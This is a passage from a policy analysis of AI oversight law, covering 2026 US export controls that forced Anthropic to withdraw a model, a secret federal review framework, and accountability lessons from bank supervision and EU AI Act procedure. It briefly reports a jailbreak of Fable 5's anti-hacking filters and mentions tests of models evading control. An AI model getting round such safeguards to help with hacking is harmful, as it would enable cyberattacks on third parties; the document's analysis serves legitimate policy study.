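| Gives no reason for choosing the developer | Applies to every developer above a published spending threshold | *Barlow's* favours neutral criteria |
| States no purpose | Tests whether named models can evade control or assist cyberattacks | *Burger* and *Deutsche Bahn* require a defined scope |
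| Continuous access | Six months, renewable with fresh written reasons | *Cedar Point* and EU proportionality |
| Access to the weights | Approved tests on the developer's servers, with no copying | EU proportionality; less risk of a claim under *Monsanto* |
| No rule on secrecy | Findings stay confidential except for a summary that the developer can contest | *Monsanto* and *Reilly* protect trade secrets |
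| Fines begin on refusal | A judge hears objections before fines begin, and the developer preserves evidence meanwhile | *Patel* requires prior review |
| No rule on questioning staff | Staff explain technical records but need not incriminate themselves | *DB v Consob* and the Fifth Amendment |

If a statute clearly authorised the redrafted order, it would have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge in either system, though this is not certain. However, residents with a defined purpose are less likely to notice things nobody thought to ask about. Legislators could reduce this drawback by letting residents report anything dangerous they come across while working, but requiring a new order before they investigate it further.

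However Congress drafts the law, a licensing system would strengthen the case for resident evaluators under the search and property rulings but invite a First Amendment challenge that a law limited to inspection might escape. Congress could reduce the risk by putting licensing and inspection in separate provisions and stating that each survives if a court strikes down the other. If a court struck down licensing, resident evaluators might lose the legal support of a licence, but the regulator would keep its power to demand documents and could still seek a warrant to inspect.

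## Control of model releases in the United States without a new statute

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a licensing law, an inspection law or a court order. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model because the government asked it to. By August the White House had written rules for reviewing future models before release, and it has refused to publish them. Officials relied on requests, the president's general authority, or a statute Congress had passed for another purpose. The Biden administration had also used an older statute this way in 2023.

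| Date | Government's step | Authority claimed | What the authority was made for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden requires reports on the largest models | Defense Production Act | Directing industry for national defence |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary review before release | "the Constitution and the laws"; no statute named | Running the executive branch |
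| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Export-control law | Keeping sensitive technology from foreign adversaries |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None made public | – |
| August | White House completes its review framework | None made public | – |

### Reports in 2023 and voluntary review in 2026

Under Biden's order, companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed to supply the military during the Korean War, not to supervise software. But the Act also lets officials survey industry, which made it a better basis for requiring reports than for blocking a release. Trump revoked the order on the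 first day of his second term.

Trump's own order came out in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

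Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order nevertheless creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer unhappy with its review would need another basis for a remedy.

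### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the filters and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

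The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The Decoder reports instead that the 90 minutes began when the written order arrived at about 5.20 p.m. In both accounts, Anthropic had no written description of the flaw. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

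Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, that he cited an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models. He gave no facts to support that finding.

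Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The shutdown made the order look better suited to its purpose than it was. A flaw in Fable's filters would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one, but the order required a licence only for foreigners' access. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept selling the same model to Americans. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who examined the order three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), pointed out that barring them might exclude some of the people needed to repair the flaw.

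### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

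Lutnick cited two provisions. One restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in a set of named countries, though his letter covered people from every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either of them reaches ordinary use of a model. Its argument runs as follows:

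1. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.
2. This applies only to a "release", which means revealing the technology itself. Commerce has said that potential access is not enough.
3. Someone who uses Fable types a request and reads an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.
4. So using the model is probably not a release, in which case Commerce had no power to stop foreigners in the United States from using it.

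The rule on disclosures to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it. Commerce could argue that distillation lets a rival rebuild much of a model's ability, but it is hard to see why a laborious method of copying should matter for models and not for software.

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool. That would be a good argument for controlling such answers but a weaker one for blocking the whole model, since most people ask Fable for other things. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill would have been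 largely unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on the question. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress had asked whether the department had followed the statute's process of interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

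One of the main criticisms of the episode is that there was no clear way to appeal, and export law makes this problem worse. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export controls from the Act's judicial review provisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but those cases are harder to win, and few companies could keep their best product off the market while they waited for a ruling.

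### The evidence of danger

Officials feared that people, including foreign intelligence services, could use Fable for serious hacking. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said the jailbreak Amazon found enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said the government had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried China might copy the model through distillation.

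Anthropic described the finding very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, a demonstration it reviewed exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

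Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate because defenders ask models such questions every day. They do, but attackers need to find the same flaws, and a filter that can't distinguish the two may let a disguised attack through. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a better objection, because withdrawing Fable achieved little if a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models.

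Neither Amazon's report nor any NSA assessment of it appears to be public. The government may have known of something worse than Anthropic described, since agencies do not always reveal what they can do with a flaw. But outsiders have only the accounts of Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and of officials who needed to justify removing it. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely or large the harm was, so outsiders cannot judge whether preventing it was worth the shutdown.

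### The return of Mythos and the limits on GPT-5.6

Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not explain what the company had promised. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

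Mythos 5, the model without Fable's filters, therefore came back first, but only for organisations that officials had approved. This fits the government's stated concern about who might get access, but doesn't indicate whether Anthropic had repaired the flaw in Fable.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of to the public. The company said it did this at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. It added that government vetting of who gets access should not become "the long-term default", as RANE (2026) reports. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

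OpenAI's statement documents the request, but we can only infer why the company complied. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats it as certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, since the whole industry had noticed, but OpenAI may also have wanted a good relationship with the government or shared its concern about hacking. The request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, not much less than the 18 days the export controls lasted. A request also leaves a developer less to challenge in court, because officials can reply that the developer agreed.

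The two restrictions persuaded several observers that the country now effectively had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it "de facto involuntary" on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. The system had no published rules, though the framework the president had ordered might have supplied them.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. On 4 August it invited large technology companies to review the framework and told the press it had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

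People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A small company with a promising model might therefore not know whether the government expects to see that model. Large companies got to read the document, which is why Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says the secrecy helps established firms.

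The administration's defenders cited national security and said that the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right to separate the two, because a published test question could help a developer or an adversary prepare for the test, whereas the deadline for a decision, the official who makes it and the way to contest it would reveal nothing about hacking.

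Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts need to be able to identify government action in order to review it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents.

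The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists three kinds of record:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model.

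The messages are some of the best evidence that the system operates in practice. Officials were approving individual customers from lists that companies had submitted, both before the framework existed and for at least six weeks after it was completed. The index does not show whether they ever rejected a customer.

One of the government's grounds for withholding the records was that their release could cause grave damage to national security. That exemption applies only to properly classified records, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The government may have classified the framework since then, or the official may have been wrong. The government's answer on legal authority is also unsatisfying. A draft written nine days before the president signed the order might record lawyers' views, but the public still does not know which statute, if any, officials believe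 supports the review.

In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed other questions the framework leaves open, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. September's request to delay AISI's access had made the last question urgent. Conner also wrote the Center's article on de facto licensing, so the two articles are not independent support for that description.

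### Suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the letter arrived. The company had insisted on limits to how the military could use Claude, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official saying that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now regretted it.

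These facts show hostility, but they do not show that hostility caused the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials were not seriously alarmed by Fable and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). Other evidence against retaliation is that one of Anthropic's investors raised the alarm, officials first asked the company to act voluntarily, and they lifted the controls within three weeks.

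OpenAI's treatment is harder to interpret. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) saw it as answering whether Anthropic was a special case. That treatment does show that Anthropic was not the only company officials restricted. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. The difference could reflect favouritism, or the fact that Anthropic had refused a request and OpenAI had not.

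Officials could also have sincerely believed that Fable was dangerous and still been less patient with Anthropic than with a friendlier company. The public record doesn't rule this out. Published criteria would let outsiders compare how officials treated models with similar abilities. Without them, even a fair decision will look suspicious to anyone who knows about the dispute.

### Whether to build a gate

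On 7 May, five weeks before the export order, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned against any system of pre-release approval. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he argued that a government that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first demand a safeguard against cyberweapons, and later an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy. He pointed to China, where officials turned a registry of algorithms into a licensing system that enforces "core socialist values". He would rely instead on voluntary testing by CAISI.

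Anthropic regained part of its market after making undisclosed commitments about future releases, the kind of bargain Loesel warned of. But his comparison with China depends on officials then demanding changes to a model's political views, and no public evidence suggests they did. American courts and newspapers also make such a demand harder to impose and to hide, though secrecy about the framework weakens that protection.

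The episode gives less support to Loesel's remedy. The United States had no licensing law in June, Anthropic had already let the government test Fable voluntarily, and the company says officials explicitly approved its deployment. Commerce stopped the model anyway. The government can use older powers to stop a model even if Congress never creates a licensing system. To get the result Loesel wants, Congress would have to narrow those powers as well, for example by declaring that remote use of a model is not an export. The bill that the House passed in January would expand them instead.

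Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, draws the opposite lesson. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Because a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the order, endorsing a power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

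The case that governments will act without a new statute is fairly strong. Within three years, two presidents from different parties used older laws, although Biden used his only to require reports. Powers taken from older laws also tend to be hard to tailor to the problem. Martijn Rasser, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), attributes this to the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and the lack of proportionate remedies. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A regulator with the power to order a repair could have set a deadline for it, but the export letter could only stop people from using the model.

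A power written into statute is much less certain to replace those borrowed from other laws. The disclaimer in section 3(c) of the June order applied only to that section, so Commerce could require a licence ten days later under a different law without contradicting it. A statute that limited one power could fail in the same way, because an official who disliked its conditions could go back to export controls. Conner anticipates this by asking for the safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used". This may be the most important part of his proposal and the hardest to enact, since presidents of both parties guard their national security powers.

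The episode also cannot show how this administration would have used a statutory power. A 14-day emergency order issued on 12 June would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls, so Fable might have returned only a few days earlier. The larger difference is that Commerce would have had to show a judge the evidence to keep the order in force, and an administration acting on a pretext might have been unwilling to try.

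The two lessons conflict less if the power is limited to emergencies. Licensing gives officials leverage over every release even when they do nothing. Under an emergency power they have to act first, and a statute can require them to explain why. Loesel's objection is therefore a good argument against requiring approval before release, but a weaker one against a temporary order. The GPT-5.6 restriction complicates both positions, because a company that expects an order may accept a private request instead, in which case neither a judge nor the public will learn the reasons.

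## How oversight powers become unaccountable, and what prevents it

A legislature can validly give a regulator a power without giving anyone a way to check how officials use it. The White House's unpublished framework is an obvious example of unchecked power, but the same problem can arise under a detailed public statute.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, here a regulator, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences, from a court annulling a decision to calls for a minister's resignation. An audit office that can't punish anyone still counts as a forum if parliament can act on what it exposes.

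Bovens argues that officials are held to account only if they can face consequences; otherwise they are merely supplying information. Publishing data is therefore not enough, because no particular body has to scrutinise it, and neither is consulting the industry, because that happens before officials act. The AI Office could publish all its guidelines in draft and hold a workshop on each without ever having to justify an order.

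Accountability can fail even if officials stay within their powers. Suppose the European Commission orders Tarn, the invented company whose filters let through 8% of attacks, to withdraw its model. If officials cite "systemic risk" but give no facts, they haven't explained their decision. If judges can't see the test results, or legislators have nobody who understands them, they can't ask useful questions. And if a court annuls the order two years later, when the model is obsolete and Tarn's customers have gone, the judgment changes very little. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, treats building the capability to impose sanctions as part of accountability. Courts and legislatures also have to build the capability to understand technical evidence.

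A forum may also choose not to use its powers. The Center for American Progress called for hearings on the administration's control of model releases, but acknowledged that the current Congress might avoid them for fear of upsetting the president. In that case, it wanted the next Congress to make the subject a priority. Hearings are now more likely because Democrats take control in January 2027, but oversight that depends on an election result is not very reliable.

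### Bank examiners and informal pressure

American bank supervisors have long had discretionary power over private companies. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta place bank supervision at the centre of a long contest over whether clear rules or officials' discretion should govern finance. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* concedes that supervisors can have real power with limited accountability, but says they often use that power effectively.

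Much of this power is informal. An examiner who finds a fault can list it as a "matter requiring attention", which is not a formal order and carries no fine. But examiners also rate the bank, and a poor rating can hold up a merger or expansion, so banks usually do what examiners suggest. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* observes that the threat of punishment gives supervisors leverage in negotiations. Wills counts a version of this as an advantage, because forthcoming companies can hope for lighter oversight. But that hope may also lead a company to grant a request that has no legal basis.

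The Bank Policy Institute, which represents the biggest American banks, complains that more than 5,000 examiners have gained "operational control of our nation's banks", according to American Affairs. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, and the article argues that supervisors earned their reputation for competence by promoting bank safety. Informal advice also has advantages. An examiner can raise a small problem by phone, and the bank can fix it the same week without lawyers or embarrassment.

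Oversight becomes unaccountable when informal advice replaces a decision that officials would have to defend. Between March 2022 and May 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, sent letters asking some of those banks to pause or not expand their cryptocurrency business. The agency's inspector general found in October 2023 that the FDIC had set no timetable for reviewing the banks' answers and had not explained what would end the review. The public saw the letters only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit backed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

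The FDIC may have been right to worry about cryptocurrency, since two banks with many cryptocurrency customers closed in March 2023. But a pause with no criteria for ending it can become a ban that no official ever has to justify. An AI regulator could create the same problem by telling a developer, in an informal call, that it would prefer more testing before a launch.

### Open-ended triggers

If a law lets officials act whenever they are "concerned", they can choose a company first and find a reason afterwards. Courts can do little about this, because the law sets no clear limit for judges to enforce.

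Bank examiners used to consider "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would harm a bank. The concern has some basis, because a bank that loses its customers' confidence can fail within days. But examiners had no agreed way to measure the risk, and they could use it to object to a lawful customer whose business was merely unpopular. Federal bank regulators began removing reputation risk from their examinations in 2025.

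The American framework for AI models reportedly leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined, and the rules for choosing trusted partners are secret. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. The Center is a critic of the administration and offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But if it did, outsiders would have no published rule to check the decisions against.

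Published criteria are the natural safeguard. A law could use a spending threshold to define which companies it covers, as some of the bills do, and require officials to state which listed risk they are investigating. Wills recommends limiting supervision to the most serious risks, because its scope tends to grow and officials then pay less attention to the dangers that justified it.

Precise criteria make a power less adaptable and let developers see how to stay just outside it. A legislature can reduce these problems by setting fairly loose criteria for asking questions and tight ones for withdrawing a product.

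### Secrecy at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve treats its examination reports and ratings as its own property, and a bank that reveals them without permission can face criminal penalties. This secrecy is meant to prevent news of a poor rating from starting a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. But it also stops banks from complaining publicly about unreasonable examiners and keeps the public from seeing when examiners are ineffective.

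Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from about $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Examiners found serious weaknesses in its plans for surviving a sudden loss of deposits, but the Federal Reserve rated its governance satisfactory until 2022. That August, supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have required improvements. They had not delivered it when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and the bank failed the next morning.

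The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. It counted 31 open supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. It concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. The Federal Reserve also blamed weaker rules for mid-sized banks and poor management at the bank itself.

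At Silicon Valley Bank, secrecy hid officials who were too slow to act, rather than the bullying that critics of secret supervision usually imagine. Depositors, investors and most members of Congress could not know that so many warnings were unresolved, so they could not ask why. Two months after the bank failed, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision", a title Tarullo (2026) finds revealing. Tarullo also cites an article by Feldberg, Mott and Cetina whose title blames regulation instead, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*. Outsiders could debate which was at fault only because the Federal Reserve released the examination records after the failure.

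An AI regulator could fail in the same way. Suppose the AI Office had sent one developer 31 warnings about weak containment of its agents and the developer had fixed none of the problems. The public would see that the company was being supervised and might reasonably feel reassured, although the regulator would be achieving nothing.

Officials can reveal a good deal about their warnings without publishing them. The Federal Reserve already reports how many supervisory findings are open across groups of banks. An AI regulator could do the same and add the age of the oldest finding, though with so few developers, readers might guess which company was responsible. A legislative committee could see the names in a closed session, and a judge could read the whole file in private. Neither would help the public much, but officials would know that someone outside the agency might ask why a serious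 warning was still open after a year.

### Companies that dare not appeal

A right of appeal does little good if companies are afraid to use it. In 1994 Congress told each federal banking agency to set up an internal process for appealing examiners' important decisions, with safeguards against retaliation by examiners. The safeguards suggest that legislators took the risk of retaliation seriously. A 2015 study by the law professor Julie Andersen Hill found that banks seldom appeal.

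The low number of appeals may mean that banks think most decisions are fair, or that they settle disagreements before they need to appeal. But a bank that expects the same agency to examine it every year also has a financial reason not to appeal, and an AI developer would have a similar reason.

Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of winning an appeal that would save it $50 million. The appeal is worth $30 million to it on average, before legal costs. The developer also needs approval for its next ten models, and thinks there is a 40% chance that officials annoyed by the appeal would delay each of them, at a cost of $10 million per model. The expected loss from delays is 40% of $100 million, or $40 million, so the developer doesn't appeal, even though it would probably win and the officials may never have considered retaliating.

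Sometimes, when a regulated company doesn't sue its regulator, a third party can. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group, accused New York's insurance regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The insurers settled with the regulator, but the NRA sued. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. An AI law could similarly let a developer's customers challenge an order that deprived them of a model.

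Automatic review would go further. If every order restricting a model went to a judge after 14 days, a company would not have to decide whether to risk provoking its regulator by challenging one. Judges would spend time on orders that nobody disputed, but that seems manageable while only a few companies build frontier models. Automatic review would not cover informal requests like the one OpenAI accepted in June. A law could require officials to record in writing any request to delay or restrict a model and report it to a legislative committee. It could also create an ombudsman to hear complaints in confidence.

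Dependence on a developer can also discourage people who have evidence against it from coming forward. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, but Uuk warns that they risk worse access, higher prices or losing the model. He asked for a rule keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The final implementing regulation protects confidential information in general terms but has no express rule on complainants' identities.

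### Information collected for one purpose and used for another

A regulator that tests frontier models will accumulate trade secrets, employees' messages and a detailed list of ways to misuse the models. Other parts of the government will want some of this material. Officials may use material under one law that the company handed over under another, and the court that approved the original request may never hear about it.

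Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a well-documented example. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and those communications often include messages to and from Americans. A court opinion made public in May 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched the collected data more than 278,000 times. Some of the searches were for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and others were for people arrested at protests in 2020.

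The court could find out because auditors had records of the searches. An AI regulator could keep a similar log of who opened each file and why, and an outside auditor could check a sample. The log costs little, but the limits it helps enforce can have serious drawbacks. Officials testing a model for hacking ability might find evidence of fraud, and a strict rule would make them ignore it.

EU law has a sensible compromise. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission may use information from a competition inspection only for the purposes stated in the inspection order, but may open a new inquiry into something it happened to come across. This takes officials some time, since they have to justify the new inquiry and collect the evidence again.

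The European Commission's implementing regulation on AI deals mainly with how people outside the Commission use information. Lawyers and experts who see the file in a case may use it only for that case or for related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission must protect business secrets, but the regulation doesn't expressly bar it from using them for purposes other than the one it collected them for. A developer who objected to such use would have to rely on general EU law.

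The question is particularly sensitive in the United States because the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary framework covers. The agency protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. A test that finds a new way to attack widely used software would be useful for either purpose. There is no public evidence that the agency has used a developer's test results for its own hacking, but no published rule forbids it.

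### Investigating, judging and punishing

Even an honest official who has spent a year investigating a company is unlikely to decide that the investigation was wasted, because people who have collected evidence for a theory tend to find it convincing. Holmes's argument for separating the power to make mistakes from the power to correct them applies here.

Some agencies both investigate and decide cases, and separate the staff who do each job instead. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long brought many of its cases before judges it employed, and its commissioners heard the appeals. In 2022 the SEC disclosed that its enforcement staff had been able to open confidential memos written for the commissioners who would decide the cases. It later dismissed 42 pending cases. The agency said the lapse had not affected the outcome of the two cases it examined first, but the companies and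 people it had accused had little reason to trust that assurance.

Internal separation is still worth having because it's cheap and quick. An AI regulator could let people who took no part in the evaluation decide on fines, and keep the two groups' files separate. But if the agency has convinced itself of a mistaken conclusion, only an outside court with the power to re-examine the facts can correct it.

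Italy's competition authority both investigated a drug company and fined it €6 million. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not violate the right to a fair trial, because Italian judges could fully review the decision. Under the EU's AI regime, the Commission similarly investigates, judges and punishes, and the EU's courts can then cancel or change the fine.

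### A developer's defences in the European Union

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can ignore late replies. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. In EU competition cases, companies get at least four weeks and can ask for an oral hearing, while the implementing regulation on AI provides only for written observations.

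21 days would probably be enough for Tarn. If the findings described 400 successful attacks and an engineer needed half an hour to examine each, the work would take 200 hours, or one week for a team of five. A small company with one suitable engineer would need five weeks, though it could ask for an extension.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest without redactions, but they aren't allowed to show it to the developer. If the Commission had compared Tarn's filters with a rival's, Tarn's engineers might not see the rival's results, although they would be well placed to spot an unfair comparison. Tarn would have to hire an outside expert from the small number who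 understand such tests and don't already work for a developer.

The internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and the national authorities stay closed. This lets panel members speak candidly about a model, but Tarn might never learn that the panel was narrowly divided over the alert that started the investigation.

Several of these rights apply only to fines. For other measures, including a recall, Article 94 of the AI Act applies the procedure in the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law requires officials to state their exact grounds and normally gives a company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case officials may act first and hear the company afterwards, which makes some sense because a dangerous model can do harm while its developer prepares a reply. But a developer can then have less time to contest the loss of its product than to contest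 a fine, even though losing the product is more damaging.

The time limits protect developers less than one might expect, because the Commission's own investigative steps can extend the five-year period for imposing a fine to ten years or more. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. None of these limits restricts how long an evaluation or an interim measure may last.

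Court review is the strongest of the European safeguards, but it can be extremely slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 for abusing its dominant position. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in January 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in October 2024, more than 15 years after the original decision. The case is extreme, but it shows that European judges will overturn a very large fine. A company contesting a fine can still recover its money after a long delay, but a late victory would be worth little to a developer contesting a recall, because nobody would want the model any more. Such a developer needs a judge to suspend the order within weeks.

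### Who may publish the findings

Only the developer can use these defences, and it has no reason to complain if the Commission is too lenient. Other people can object to a weak investigation only if they know about it. Uuk asked for published summaries of evaluations, and criticised the Commission's draft for not requiring publication of summaries of enforcement decisions or the status of proceedings. He also wanted outside researchers to have a formal way to submit evidence.

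The final text, adopted in July, contains none of these things. It does let the Commission disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The Commission must first warn the owner, who has a week to object, and must give reasons before disclosing the information over an objection. So the Commission can publish a finding but never has to, and it is least likely to publish one that reflects badly on its own work. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the Commission to publish its main decisions about online platforms, with business secrets removed.

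American developers have been arguing with private evaluators over the same question. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

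Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

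Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the companies dispute part of its account. Anthropic's own description still considerably qualifies what Amodei promised, because a new evaluator that needs the company's approval does not have editorial independence. Some restrictions are reasonable. An evaluator does not need to publish the details of an unreleased product, and a week's delay while a developer fixes a flaw would also protect the public.

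The harder cases are those in which a trade secret is also evidence of risk. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might make a model cheaper to build and its reasoning harder to monitor. The developer would want to remove the passage describing that method from the report, even though it might be the most important one.

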